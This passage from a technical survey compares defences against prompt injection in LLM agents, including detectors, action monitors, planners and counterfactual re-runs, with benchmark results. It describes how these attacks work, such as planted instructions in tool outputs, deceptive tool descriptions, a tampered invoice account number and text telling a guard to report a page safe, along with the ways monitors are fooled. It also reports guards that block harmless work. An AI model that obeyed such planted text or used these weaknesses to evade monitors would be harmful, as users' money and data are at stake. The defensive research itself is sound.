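| Detector | False alarms, AgentDojo | Tasks blocked, AgentDojo | Detection, AgentDojo | Detection, τ-bench | Detection, BIPIA |
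|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Sheltron | 10.6% | 28.9% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 3.1% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
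| Judge (Qwen2.5-7B) | – | – | 57.4% | 54.3% | 14.9% |
| Judge (Llama-3.1-8B) | – | – | 55.3% | 78.3% | 8.3% |

PIGuard was the best detector on BIPIA, where it scored 95.1%, and nearly the worst on AgentDojo, where it scored 2.1%. Across all fifteen detectors, the rank correlation between these two benchmarks was 0.01. Between the two agent benchmarks it was 0.28. False alarms were much more consistent, with a rank correlation of 0.67 between the agent benchmarks, so it is useful for an operator to measure them in advance.

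Many of the false alarms were triggered by text that contained no instructions. In one banking task, the user asks the agent to change a password and pay a bill. The password tool returns a short message confirming the update, and PIGuard scores that message 1.00. If the guardian drops whatever PIGuard flags, the agent never receives the confirmation, and the task fails even though there was no attack.

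The formatting of tool outputs seems to cause some of the false alarms. Tool outputs arrive as structured records with field names, and when Liu removed the field names, PIGuard's false-alarm rate fell from 20.0% to 6.7% with almost no change in detection. Even without the field names, PIGuard caught only 3.0% of attacks at a 1% false-positive rate.

Liu's explanation is that detectors work on inputs that resemble their training data in form. PIGuard's developers had trained it on 1,116 complete BIPIA examples. These included none of the attack texts in Liu's main test, but the test's attacks came from the same source and appeared in the same kinds of email and table. PIGuard's training data also included 53 of the 62 attacks that Liu planted in τ-bench, but as short prompts rather than inside tool outputs. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the tool outputs containing those 53 attacks and 55.8% of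 those containing the other nine, so training on an attack's text did not help PIGuard detect it in a tool output.

Horizon-Labs's results also support the explanation. Liu found no benchmark attacks in its training data, but the data did include planted instructions in documents and tool responses, and the detector ranked first in both agent tests. Only these two detectors publish enough of their training data for an audit, so the explanation is plausible but untested for the rest.

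The judges caught 54–78% of injections on the agent benchmarks, fewer than the best classifiers did. Llama's 55.3% on AgentDojo is very uncertain (95% interval 27% to 75%) because a few harmless outputs with high scores determine the threshold. The prompt probably also lowered the judges' detection rates. It asked about actions the user had not requested, and on BIPIA the Qwen judge caught only 1% of injections that change how the assistant answers the user's own question. Giving the user's request to Sheltron, a small classifier, lowered its detection on AgentDojo from 20.1% to 9.0%, although its documentation doesn't describe this use, which the software accepts.

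All these detection rates are higher than an operator should expect. Liu used only static attacks and set each threshold on the same harmless texts used for the test, which an operator cannot do.

### Rules for the text behind an action

A judge checking a long email thread has to read a lot of irrelevant text. *AgentWatcher* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) narrows down what the judge reads by starting from the action the agent has just proposed and looking for the text that led to it.

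AgentWatcher feeds the user's request, the outside text and the proposed action through a language model, and records how much attention the action's tokens pay to each token of the outside text. Call this average attention *a*. AgentWatcher then slides a window of *w* = 10 tokens along the text and scores each position *i*:

$$S(i) = \frac{1}{w}\sum_{k=0}^{w-1} a_{i+k}$$

It takes the highest-scoring window, adds the 150 tokens before it and the 50 after, and repeats this until it has three passages that don't overlap. The passages total 630 tokens, however long the original was. Attention is a rough guide to what caused an action. Attribution tests, which re-run the agent with parts of its input removed, measure influence more directly.

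A second model, the monitor, reads these passages with the user's request, the proposed action and a list of written rules. Some rules describe injections, such as instructions to do work beyond the task, and others describe exceptions. The monitor writes a short explanation, answers yes or no and, if yes, copies out the suspect instruction. An operator can read the explanation and change the rules, which is impossible with a classifier that only returns a number.

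On 200 AgentDojo cases, AgentWatcher reduced the attack success rate (ASR) from 22% to 1% or less, while benign utility fell from 73% to 71%. Most of the reduction in ASR came from the monitor. ASR on AgentDojo was the same when the monitor was given the whole text without the attention step. The attention step helped more on long documents. In a code-completion test, it reduced ASR for one type of attack from 10% to 3%.

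Wang and colleagues tried adaptive attacks only in the same code-completion test. They used PAIR and a similar search method, TAP, to attack the agent and the monitor together. ASR fell from 55% to 6% under PAIR and from 60% to 8% under TAP. These are good results, but they don't show how AgentWatcher would do against an adaptive attacker when the agent can send email or money.

The rules can misclassify ordinary requests from other people. In one test, the user wanted to buy a pencil set, and the agent's context included an email from a friend asking for a light bulb, with the friend's own account details for payment. AgentWatcher flagged the email as an injection. The email is harmless but breaks several sensible rules, and its text alone is not enough to tell whether it is an injection.

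The exceptions may be a bigger weakness. Under one, content from a source the user named is treated as benign, and under another, an instruction that leads to a necessary tool call is not an injection. In the invoice example, the user named the supplier's email and the payment is necessary, so these exceptions, read literally, would exempt the line that changes the account number.

AgentWatcher takes 8.2 seconds per check on a data-centre graphics card. Wang and colleagues suggest running it only before risky actions.

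### Asking which instructions the model will follow

Kang and colleagues' IntentGuard checks whether the protected model is about to follow instructions in a text, rather than whether the text looks like an attack. For example, a teacher's email about how to submit homework contains instructions, but they do no harm if the agent is only summarising the email.

The check happens inside the protected model's own reasoning, in three steps:

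1. **List the instructions.** The software writes the opening words of the model's reasoning, so that the model continues by listing the instructions it intends to follow. When the model tries to finish reasoning, the software makes it revise the list. A worked example in the prompt shows a model that changes its mind halfway and admits it.
2. **Trace each one to its source.** The software compares each listed instruction with short stretches of the input by counting shared words. A similarity above 0.7 counts as a match.
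3. **Act on the match.** If the matching text is untrusted, IntentGuard either asks the user or masks the text and runs the model again.

Kang and colleagues assumed an attacker with complete knowledge of the defence and the model. With Qwen3-32B, the strongest attack, PAIR, succeeded 72.3% of the time on AgentDojo without a defence and 9.2% with IntentGuard. On Mind2Web, a benchmark of tasks on real websites, IntentGuard reduced the attack success rate from 100% to 8.5%. It raised no false alarms in tests without attacks.

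The method relies on the model listing its intentions honestly and completely, so an attacker can defeat it by making the model follow an instruction without listing it. Under PAIR attack, the model carried out 10.9% of all the instructions in the AgentDojo test without listing them. It carried out only 30.2% in total, so more than a third of the instructions it followed were missing from its list. These figures include the users' own instructions, so they don't show how many attacks escaped detection this way.

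IntentGuard also treats every instruction from untrusted content as malicious. A user who wants an assistant to work through the to-do items in an email first has to mark that email as trusted, and any injection in it would then be trusted too.

### A guard for web pages

A web-browsing agent sees both a page's code and a screenshot of the page, and either can contain an injection. *WebAgentGuard* (Chen, Cao et al., 2026) trains a guard model that reads the code, the screenshot and the user's request. The guard writes out its reasoning, then allows or refuses the agent's next action. A refusal goes to the user, and the task ends unless the user overrules it.

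The guard runs while the agent is deciding what to do. The larger of its two versions, with 8 billion parameters, takes 3.2 seconds per step, and the agents in the study take 5.4 to 7.7 seconds, so the guard doesn't slow them down. But because it doesn't wait for the agent's decision, it can't see the action it is approving.

Chen and colleagues trained the guard on web pages that GPT-5 wrote on 164 topics, with instructions inserted into about half of them. On new pages of the same kind, the 8-billion-parameter version caught 98.4% of injections with no false alarms. On popular real websites with deceptive pop-ups, it caught 90.2% and flagged about 8% of the harmless pages, judging by the published accuracy and precision. This fits Liu's finding that detectors do best on inputs like their training data.

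The results with complete agents were better. Attacks on a browser agent running Gemini 2.0 Pro succeeded 84–97% of the time without the guard and never with it. Agents completed somewhat fewer ordinary tasks with the guard, especially on shopping sites, where tasks take more steps. Letting the user clear a wrongly flagged page with a single approval recovered part of the loss.

The team also added text to the malicious pages that told the guard to report them as safe. Detection mostly rose, to 100% on one benchmark, presumably because such text is an obvious sign of an attack. The wording was fixed, so this was not an adaptive attack. In two failures that Chen and colleagues examined, the guard identified the injection early in its reasoning but then lost track of it and judged the page safe. An adaptive attacker could look for text that causes this mistake.

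### Two attorneys and a judge

Wu and Maslowski tried to reduce false alarms with CourtGuard, in which one model argues that a text is an injection, another argues that it is harmless, and a third reads both arguments and decides. They compared this with a model that decides alone, testing both on 5,000 attack emails from a public hacking contest and 330 harmless prompts containing words that often trigger detectors.

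| Model | Attacks caught, single judge | Attacks caught, CourtGuard | Harmless prompts passed, single judge | Harmless prompts passed, CourtGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 95.7% | 73.8% | 58.5% | 73.6% |
| Llama-3.3-8B | 59.8% | 14.9% | 90.6% | 94.6% |
| Phi-4-mini | 17.4% | 25.6% | 99.1% | 99.1% |

CourtGuard passed about 6 percentage points more harmless prompts on average and caught about 20 points fewer attacks. Raising the threshold for flagging a prompt could produce much of the same trade-off with a third as many model calls. Wu and Maslowski didn't compare the two systems at equal false-positive rates, which would have settled the question. They also didn't test adaptive attacks.

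### Why a flag needs a second check

Even the best detection rate in Liu's AgentDojo test leads to mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose an agent reads 100,000 tool outputs and 0.1% of them, or 100, contain an injection. A detector that catches 82.2% of injections raises about 82 true alarms. If it also flags 1% of the 99,900 harmless outputs, it raises 999 false ones. The share of alarms that are real, called the precision, is

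$$\frac{82.2}{82.2 + 999} \approx 7.6\%$$

An operator who blocked every flagged output would block twelve harmless ones for every attack stopped. The false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.08%, with no loss of detection, for half the alarms to be real. Existing tests are too small to establish such a rate. Horizon-Labs raised no false alarms on AgentDojo's 339 harmless outputs, but a detector that wrongly flags almost 0.9% of harmless outputs would still have about a 5% chance of the same result.

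*PIDS-Bench* (2026) did the same calculation with the measured error rates of two other classifiers. When one text in ten was an injection, 89% of the better classifier's alarms were real, compared with 7% when one in a thousand was.

Running a second check on only the flagged outputs makes the number of alarms manageable. The first detector in the example flags 1,081 of 100,000 outputs. AgentWatcher takes 8.2 seconds per output, so it would need about two and a half hours to examine those, compared with more than nine days for all 100,000. If the second check kept 95% of the true alarms and cleared 95% of the false ones, 78 true and 50 false alarms would remain, so 61% of the remaining alarms would be real.

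Heimann and colleagues tested such an arrangement on their contracts. Off-the-shelf detectors did very badly, and one flagged 92% of clean documents. The team got better results by having Claude Haiku 4.5, a cheap general-purpose model, judge first and the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 recheck whatever Haiku flagged. The pair flagged none of the 683 clean contracts and caught 90.0% of the attacks that give the reviewer unauthorised instructions, as many as Haiku alone. It cost less than a sixth as much as using Opus for everything.

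They also tried a simpler remedy, which was to accept only flags where Haiku was at least 95% confident. This caught 84.4% of attacks and still flagged 0.53% of clean contracts. It differed most from the Opus recheck on a harmless instruction that asked AI reviewers to mention the contract's date. Haiku flagged this instruction 80% of the time, or 65% with the confidence rule, while the Opus recheck removed all of these false alarms. Haiku was often confident when it was wrong, so filtering by its confidence was a poor substitute for a second model's check.

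The second check has to make different mistakes from the first. Two classifiers that both react to field names will both flag the password confirmation. Evidence from outside the text, such as past payment records, is better still.

Rechecking flagged inputs doesn't stop attacks that the first detector misses. In the worked example, 18 of the 100 injected outputs pass that detector and reach the agent. Stopping them requires a check that runs even when the input looked harmless, such as a check of the payment the agent is about to make.

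## Checking proposed actions against the user's request

Before an agent takes an action such as sending a payment, most guardians in this section compare it with the user's request. They work out which actions the request permits and hold back any tool call that doesn't fit.

### Written rules turned into code

Xiang and colleagues' GuardAgent, the first guardian agent, checks actions against the operator's safety rules instead of the user's request. It receives those rules, a description of the protected agent, the user's input and a log of that agent's reasoning and actions. A language model plans the check, with similar past cases as examples, and turns the plan into a short program using functions that the operator supplies. The software then runs the program. If the program finds a violation, GuardAgent refuses the action and lists the records or rules concerned.

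Running code prevents a kind of mistake that models make when they judge in prose. In one test, a nurse asked a question that required both the medication and diagnosis databases, but the rules barred nurses from the diagnosis database. The model judging in prose added that database to the nurse's permitted list and approved the request. GuardAgent's program compared the required databases with the written list and refused the request.

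With GPT-4, GuardAgent made the correct yes-or-no decision on 98.7% of 316 hospital requests, and the prose judge did so on 97.5%. The gap was wider for identifying everything the user was not allowed to see, which GuardAgent did for 97.5% of the forbidden requests and the prose judge for 67.9%. On 200 web tasks with rules about matters such as age and membership, GuardAgent made the right decision 90.0% of the time and the prose judge 82.5%. GuardAgent still missed a fifth of the violations in these tasks. Code applies a rule reliably, but a model must first identify the rule as relevant, and GPT-4 sometimes failed to connect a long, detailed request with a rule about films and music.

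Xiang and colleagues also tried writing the rules into the protected agent's own prompt. The hospital agent, again using GPT-4, then answered only 3.2% of the permitted questions correctly, which is a good argument for using a separate guardian.

The operator's rules can limit the size of the invoice payment, but they can't confirm the supplier, because the operator doesn't know which one the user wants to pay today. GuardAgent also reads the protected agent's log before it writes its safety check, and after an injection that log could repeat the attacker's text.

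### Why derive the permissions first

*The Task Shield* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2024) compares an agent's actions with the user's goals. A model extracts every instruction from the conversation, including the agent's plans, its tool calls and anything in a tool output that reads like an instruction. The model scores from 0 to 1 how much each instruction contributes to each of the user's goals, and Task Shield adds up the scores. If the total is 0, it blocks the call or sends the agent a warning with a reminder of the goals. With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, this cut the attack success rate (ASR) from 47.7% to 2.1% and raised utility under attack from 50.1% to 69.8%. The defense was weakest in the banking environment, where the ASR was 6.3%.

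Those attacks were static. Task Shield's model judges each instruction in the context of the whole conversation, including tool outputs, so an attacker can try to persuade it that a payment helps the user. This is easier because an instruction passes if its contribution is anything above zero.

A guardian can avoid this by deriving the permissions in a component that never reads untrusted content, so the planted line can't widen the list of permissions. *IPIGuard* (An, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), for instance, plans the tool calls and the dependencies between them before the agent touches any external data. Comparing an action with the list is also easier than detection, because the guardian only has to check whether a payment was on the list, rather than decide whether a text is malicious.

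The drawback is that the component receives only the user's request. When a short request leaves the details to a document, the resulting permissions lack those details.

### PlanGuard's three cases

*PlanGuard* (Gong and Deng, 2026) gives an isolated planner the user's request and the definitions of the available tools. The planner returns a reference set of actions, each with a tool name and parameters. For example, if the user asks the assistant to pay the bill in a supplier's email, the set might contain reading that email and sending a payment. PlanGuard compares each call the agent proposes with this set.

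- **The call matches.** The assistant proposes to read the email with exactly the parameters in the reference set. PlanGuard lets the call through.
- **The tool is not in the set.** A planted line makes the assistant try to share the user's files. No listed action uses that tool, so PlanGuard blocks the call without consulting a model.
- **The tool is in the set but the parameters differ.** The assistant proposes a payment with an amount and an account number that the planner never had. PlanGuard suspends the call and passes it to a second stage.

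In the second stage, a language model decides whether the difference is harmless. It often is, as when the planner writes "last_week" and the agent writes "lastweek". Gong and Deng tested this on InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 attacks on agents with tools. They instructed the protected agent to obey any command in a tool's output, so that its safety training would not hide the guardian's effect. PlanGuard reduced the share of successful attacks from 72.8% to zero. The first stage alone also stopped every attack, but it wrongly blocked 27% of harmless actions in one half of the benchmark and 38% in the other. Adding the second stage cut these rates to 1.0% and 3.3%.

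The perfect score mostly shows that the defence stops attacks that use unlisted tools. InjecAgent has 17 tools for the user's tasks and 62 others for the attacker's goals, so an attack normally needs a tool that the planner had no reason to list. The benchmark hardly tests whether the second stage can recognise a payment to the wrong account.

The second stage is also less isolated than the first. Its model reads the reasoning that the agent wrote before proposing the call, and an agent compromised by an injection may repeat the attacker's pretext there. Gong and Deng argue that an attacker would struggle to fit persuasive text into a parameter such as a date or an amount, because the tool would reject the malformed value. But the agent's reasoning is free text, so no such format check applies to it, and Gong and Deng didn't test an adaptive attack. VISTA, the checker in *IntentGuard* by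 Cheng, Yao and colleagues (2026; unrelated to Kang and colleagues' system of that name), is designed to avoid relying on the agent's reasoning because it may contain the attacker's pretext.

For the invoice, the second stage has little information to check the payment against, even if nobody tries to fool it. It receives the user's request, the reference set, the proposed payment and the agent's reasoning, but the correct account number may not appear in any of them. Gong and Deng acknowledge this limit with almost the same example. The planner can confirm that the user wanted to make a payment, but not who should receive it.

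### VIGIL

PlanGuard's planner trusts the tool definitions it receives. Many agents now load tools from outside providers, through standards such as the Model Context Protocol (MCP), and a dishonest provider can write anything in a tool's description. A planner that reads the description is therefore reading untrusted content. *VIGIL* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) calls this channel the tool stream and treats everything in it as hostile. The stream includes both the descriptions and the feedback that tools return while they run, such as results and error messages.

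The system has five components:

1. The **intent anchor** reads only the user's request, *q*. It writes a sketch of the task and a set of constraints, *C*, that don't change afterwards. Each step of the sketch contains exactly one action and lists the kinds of operation it allows and forbids, such as reading, searching, communicating or moving money. For the invoice, the steps might be to read the bill, find the amount, pay and report back. The last step never allows a tool call.
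2. The **perception sanitizer** rewrites tool descriptions and feedback before the rest of the system uses them. Its prompt deletes every sentence that contains an order, a recommendation, a claim of urgency, a warning or a suggested parameter value. It keeps the plain account of what the tool does and the documentation of its parameters. When in doubt, it deletes.
3. The **speculative reasoner** looks for ways to carry out the current step. If several tools would do, it proposes all of them. It labels each candidate with its type of operation and with the earlier step that supplied each argument. Nothing runs yet.
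4. The **grounding verifier** accepts or rejects each candidate. When more than one passes, a further prompt picks the tool that does the least beyond what the step needs.
5. The **validated trajectory memory** stores approved paths so that later tasks need less checking. After a rejection, VIGIL backtracks and tries another path.

A path, or trajectory, is a sequence of actions. Call it τ, and its labels *M*. The verifier's rule is

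$$V(\tau, C, q) = V_{\text{compliance}}(M, C) \wedge V_{\text{entailment}}(\tau, q)$$

where ∧ means that both tests must succeed. The compliance test compares the labels with the constraints. In Lin and colleagues' travel example, the constraints allow payments only to merchants, so a transfer to a private person fails. The entailment test then determines whether the path is a necessary step towards what the user wanted. A payment to a merchant for an unrelated purchase would pass the first test but should fail the second.

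A language model performs both tests. It never has to decide whether something is safe in general, so an attacker has less room to persuade it. But the reasoner derives the labels partly from the tool's own description. If that description is false and the sanitizer leaves it in place, the compliance test compares accurate constraints with inaccurate labels.

The invoice's false account number could also pass the checks. The sanitizer should remove the planted line if it is phrased as an order, but the number may simply appear as the supplier's account. In that case, the proposed payment is the right type of operation, its argument comes from the right step, and the user asked for the payment.

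### What SIREN measured

Lin and colleagues built the SIREN benchmark to test attacks through the tool stream. It extends AgentDojo to 496 tools, many of which overlap in function, and makes tools fail at random so agents must recover from errors. SIREN has 959 attacks through tool descriptions and feedback, plus 949 ordinary AgentDojo attacks through data such as emails.

The table gives the ASR for each type of attack on agents running Qwen3-max and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

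| Type of attack | Cases | Qwen, no defence | Qwen, VIGIL | Gemini, no defence | Gemini, VIGIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orders in a tool description | 174 | 88.5% | 16.1% | 64.9% | 23.0% |
| False prerequisites in a description | 184 | 71.2% | 1.1% | 69.6% | 1.6% |
| Attractive but false descriptions | 179 | 65.4% | 24.0% | 54.2% | 38.0% |
| Orders in a tool's result | 272 | 75.4% | 0.0% | 56.6% | 0.0% |
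| False error messages | 150 | 67.3% | 3.3% | 48.7% | 2.7% |
| **All tool-stream attacks** | 959 | 73.8% | 8.1% | 58.9% | 12.0% |
| **Attacks through data** | 949 | 38.9% | 0.3% | 16.7% | 0.2% |

No other defence in the comparison had a lower overall ASR on the tool stream. The next best, the simple filter that chooses the agent's tools in advance, had an ASR of 20.1% on Qwen and 18.6% on Gemini. CaMeL stopped every attack through data, but 25.3% and 27.8% of attacks through tools succeeded. MELON, which re-runs the agent to look for anomalies in its tool calls, had ASRs of 36.7% and 32.6%.

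With Qwen3-max as the agent, removing only VIGIL's verifier raises the tool-stream ASR from 8.1% to 45.1%. Removing only the sanitizer raises it to 24.2%, and removing only the anchor raises it to 15.3%. Removing the reasoner barely changes the ASR, but utility under attack drops from 27.5% to 9.1% because the agent has no alternatives to try after a rejection. Against ordinary data attacks, the sanitizer matters more than the verifier, with the ASR rising to 12.3% without the sanitizer and 7.0% without the verifier.

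### What still gets past VIGIL

Attractive but false descriptions account for 43 of the 78 successful tool-stream attacks on Qwen and 68 of the 115 on Gemini. In one of Lin and colleagues' examples, a tool is described as reading, checking and paying a bill in a single step, but it adds a hidden fee that goes to the attacker. The description contains no instruction for the sanitizer to delete, and it fits the user's request because the tool does pay bills. VIGIL's preference for simple tools should count against such a tool, and evidently often does, but the verifier has no independent evidence of what the tool's code does. Comparing the tool with the request can't reveal the fee, but an operator who reviewed the tool before installing it could find it.

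Injected instructions in tool descriptions still succeed in 16% to 23% of cases, although the sanitizer exists largely to remove them. Lin and colleagues don't explain these failures.

VIGIL is better at stopping attacks than at finishing the task. Its utility under attack on the tool stream is 27.5% with Qwen and 18.5% with Gemini, compared with 16.0% and 12.9% for the undefended agents. The published measure is strict because the agent must both complete the user's task and neutralise the attack. Still, in 64% of the Qwen cases and 70% of the Gemini cases, the attack failed but the user's task was not completed either. An attacker who only wanted to obstruct the user would have succeeded in most of those cases. On ordinary data attacks with Qwen, a rival system, DRIFT, completed more tasks than VIGIL (59.8% compared with 40.6%) but let through 14.1% of the attacks.

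VIGIL also reduces benign utility, the share of tasks completed without an attack, by an amount that depends heavily on the model. It falls from 79.6% to 74.5% on Qwen and from 65.3% to 40.8% on Gemini. Many operators would accept the first loss, but few would accept the second. Lin and colleagues attribute the larger loss to a conservative verifier and write that VIGIL still beats strict isolation by a wide margin. On Gemini, it does beat CaMeL, which completed 30.8% of the tasks, but not the simple tool filter, which completed 49.0%.

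VIGIL's checks add less overhead with use. Over 100 consecutive tasks, the average overhead settled at a roughly constant level with either 496 or 3,074 tools, because VIGIL's memory held paths it had already approved. All the attacks in SIREN are fixed texts, so these results don't show how VIGIL would perform against an attacker who revised a description after each rejection.

### When the document supplies the account number

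*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts user requests by how much they leave to outside content. A fully specified request names the action and all its details. A param-open request names the action but leaves some details to a document, as in an AgentDojo task to pay the bill in a particular file. An action-open request leaves even the choice of action to the content, as when a user asks an assistant to do everything on a to-do list at a web address.

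The invoice is param-open, and a guardian can handle it by recording where each detail should come from. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) has an isolated model turn the user's request into permissions that cover individual arguments. The model reads the request and a list of tools that the operator has reviewed, so a deceptive tool description can't affect the result. For each argument, a permission fixes an exact value taken from the request or a trusted record, requires the value to come from a particular tool's output, or, if the argument doesn't matter for security, lets the agent choose. Each permission also has a limited number of uses, usually one for a payment, so an attacker can't have the same bill paid twice.

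Ordinary program code, not a model, then compares each proposed call with the permissions. Suppose the user asks the assistant to pay the recipient named in a bill file, and a message from another source gives a different account number. The tool and the amount are right, but the account number doesn't appear in the file, so ToolFence blocks the payment.

Li, Cao and Xiao tested ToolFence on AgentDojo with six attack texts. The tests included 85 cases in which the attacker needs only the tool that the user's task already requires. With Qwen3-max as the agent, the average attack success rate fell from 21.2% to 0.0%, and benign utility fell from 66.3% to 64.3%. On a subset of tasks, the agent took 1.63 times as long with ToolFence as without a guardian, compared with 12.95 times as long with CaMeL. Attacks that unfold over many steps were harder to stop: on AgentLAB, a benchmark of such attacks,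 29.4% still succeeded, down from 76.3%.

In this report's example, however, the attacker has changed the invoice, so the false account number comes from the document that the permission names. A check of its origin alone would let it through. *AGENTCAP* (2026) uses a stricter rule. The operator marks free-form retrieved text as untrusted, and the guardian rejects a protected argument if its value appears only in such text. This blocks the attacker's account number, but it also blocks the supplier's real one unless that number is in a trusted place, such as the user's list of saved payees.

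So the guardian either accepts both numbers or rejects both, depending on whether it trusts the invoice. *Agenra* (2026), which describes a language for writing such permissions, points out that a monitor cannot enforce a requirement missing from its policy. For a first payment to a new supplier, it makes sense to show the user the account number and where it came from.

### When the document supplies the task

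Action-open requests, such as asking an assistant to complete a to-do list, are harder still because the assistant is supposed to follow instructions in retrieved data. Task Shield allows for this. Jia and colleagues give the example of a list that includes paying the electricity bill and buying groceries, and treat both as contributing to the user's request. By the same reasoning, an item that an attacker added to the list would contribute too.

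Undefended agents are most vulnerable on action-open requests. With GPT-4o-mini on AgentDojo, Ma and colleagues measured an ASR of 87.5% on these requests, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% on the other two kinds. Three defences that restrict the agent's actions or check where values come from (Progent, DRIFT and the team's own system, ROPE) kept the rate at or below 11% for every kind of request. This was partly because, on many action-open tasks, Progent and DRIFT derived permissions only for tools that read data. That blocked the attacker's item, but it also blocked any of the user's items that required changing something.

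AgentDojo understates the effect of this failure, because only 6 of its 97 user tasks require the agent to change its plan after reading something, as Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) found in *AgentDyn*. A guardian that failed all six would lose about six percentage points of benign utility. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, found that none of the five benchmarks it examined had tasks in which the content the agent reads decides its next step. Newer test sets do include such tasks. *ARGUS* (2026), for example, introduces AgentLure, which has 40 of them.

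In every AgentDyn task, the agent must follow at least one helpful instruction from a third party, such as a checkout page's requirement that the user log in first. The benchmark has 60 user tasks and 560 attack cases in shopping, software development and daily life, and the tasks take about seven steps on average. The table gives benign utility and ASR for four defences that limit what the agent can do. Progent adjusts the agent's access to tools as it works, while DRIFT starts from a plan and uses a model to approve departures from it.

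| Defence | Benign utility, GPT-4o | ASR, GPT-4o | Benign utility, Gemini 2.5 Pro | ASR, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 37.8% | 51.7% | 20.6% |
| Tool filter | 8.3% | 4.2% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 1.7% | 25.0% | 1.6% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 0.8% | 36.7% | 1.1% |

CaMeL turns the request into a fixed program before the agent reads anything, and it completed no tasks with any of the four models in the main test. The tool filter removed tools that seemed irrelevant at the start but were essential later. DRIFT, which can revise its permissions, preserved the most of the agent's usefulness but still lost nearly half of it with GPT-4o. Progent can also revise its permissions, but late in long tasks it blocked almost every useful tool, and with GPT-4o it did slightly worse than the tool filter. Meta-SecAlign-70B, the model trained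 to resist injection, did better without a guardian, completing 55.0% of the tasks with an attack success rate (ASR) of 9.0%.

Agents often stopped to ask the user for confirmation during the test, so Li, Wen and colleagues instructed them to finish every task without asking. This puts these systems at a disadvantage, because in practice asking is often the right response to an unexpected step. Asking also has limits, since Li, Cao and Xiao point out that users approve the vast majority of permission prompts.

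The AgentDyn test did not include VIGIL, but VIGIL should have the same difficulty, because its constraints come from the request and never change. Lin and colleagues describe this as a limitation for open-ended tasks whose sub-goals emerge from retrieved data.

A guardian can include a component that reads untrusted content and still be fairly safe if that component can block an action but can't approve one alone. In *Pincer* (2026), the components that authorise file access don't see what the files contain. This protects them, but it also means they can't enforce a rule such as "allow reading only if there are no secrets inside". Pincer therefore adds a vote from a component that does see the contents and requires the vote to be unanimous, so an attacker who manipulates that component still has to get past the isolated ones.

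A to-do list needs the opposite arrangement, because its content has to add a permission that the request didn't contain. ToolFence can add a permission when the agent proposes a call that no existing one covers. A separate model first reviews the exact call and decides whether the user's request makes it necessary. If it approves, ToolFence adds a permission for that call with a limited budget, and the agent has to propose the call again. This works well for a step that the planner merely overlooked, such as searching a drive for a file that the user wants to send, because the need for the search follows from the request.

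ToolFence's review can infer much less from the request when the user asks the agent to do whatever a list contains, because every item is then equally necessary. The user has in effect authorized everyone who can write on the list to instruct the agent. A guardian can still cap amounts, require confirmation for payments or check who added each item, but comparing an action with the request no longer distinguishes the user's tasks from an attacker's. Li, Cao and Xiao did not test ToolFence on AgentDyn, so it is unclear how often the review would approve a planted item or refuse a real one.

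## Re-running the agent with parts of its input removed

A guardian can also test which text led the agent to propose an action. In a counterfactual test, it reruns the agent with part of the input hidden or changed, without executing anything, and checks what the agent proposes. If the agent still proposes a payment when the user's request is hidden, something other than the request prompted it. If the agent no longer proposes the payment when one email is removed, that email probably prompted it. The test doesn't depend on knowing what attacks look like, so it should handle unfamiliar wording better than a detector does.

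### MELON hides the user's request

*MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) is based on the observation that a hijacked agent's next action depends very little on what the user asked for. At each step, MELON runs the agent a second time, replacing the user's request with a neutral task, which is to summarise the tool outputs so far and carry out any instructions in them. Harmless content should produce a summary and no tool calls, so any call that appears must come from the content.

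MELON stores these calls because the real agent may do some of the user's work first and only reach the planted instruction several steps later. It compares each call the real agent proposes with all the stored ones, using embeddings and a similarity threshold of 0.8. The comparison leaves out details that vary harmlessly, such as the body of an email. A match ends the run. If the real agent ignores a planted instruction, there is no match and the run continues.

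With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, MELON cut the average attack success rate (ASR) over four attack texts from 16.1% to 0.2%, while benign utility fell from 80.4% to 68.0%. MELON roughly doubles the cost of model calls. It compares only the tool calls from the two runs. When Zhu and colleagues compared the agent's whole response instead, the ASR for the strongest attack text rose from 1.0% to 17.3%, because the two runs can make the same call but explain it differently.

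MELON raised false alarms on 9 of AgentDojo's 97 harmless tasks. In all nine, the user had asked the agent to act on instructions in outside content. In one, the user asked it to pay a bill that contained instructions for a bank transfer to a given account. With the user's request hidden, the agent still follows the bill's instructions and proposes the same transfer, so MELON stops the payment. Zhu and colleagues argue that these alarms point to real risks, since nobody has verified the instructions. That is a fair point, but MELON stops the payment whether or not the account number is genuine, so the alarm doesn't help the user tell whether it is.

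Zhu and colleagues also examined 66 attacks that MELON missed. In 73% of them, the attacker only needed the agent to write text, such as a message persuading the user to make an expensive purchase, and MELON doesn't compare text. In another 15%, the real agent reused information it had already retrieved, while the second run looked it up again, so the calls didn't match.

The paper's subtitle describes the defence as provable, and the proof covers a version that averages the results of many re-runs, each with a different neutral task. That version's error rate falls exponentially with the number of re-runs if attacked inputs score above the threshold on average and harmless ones score below it. An attacker can look for a text that breaks this condition, and more re-runs would then make the wrong answer more likely.

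### CausalArmor measures the influence of each document

MELON's test doesn't identify the document responsible. *CausalArmor* (Kim, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) measures the influence of the user's request and of each tool output separately by removing them one at a time, a method called leave-one-out attribution.

CausalArmor runs the test only when the agent proposes a privileged action, such as sending, writing or executing something. Let *Y* be the proposed action, *C* the full input and *X* one part of it. The influence of *X* is

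$$\Delta_X = \log P(Y \mid C) - \log P(Y \mid C \text{ without } X)$$

A large positive value means that the agent would be much less likely to propose the action without *X*. Long actions tend to produce larger differences, so CausalArmor divides by the number of tokens in *Y*:

$$\bar\Delta_X = \frac{\Delta_X}{|Y|}$$

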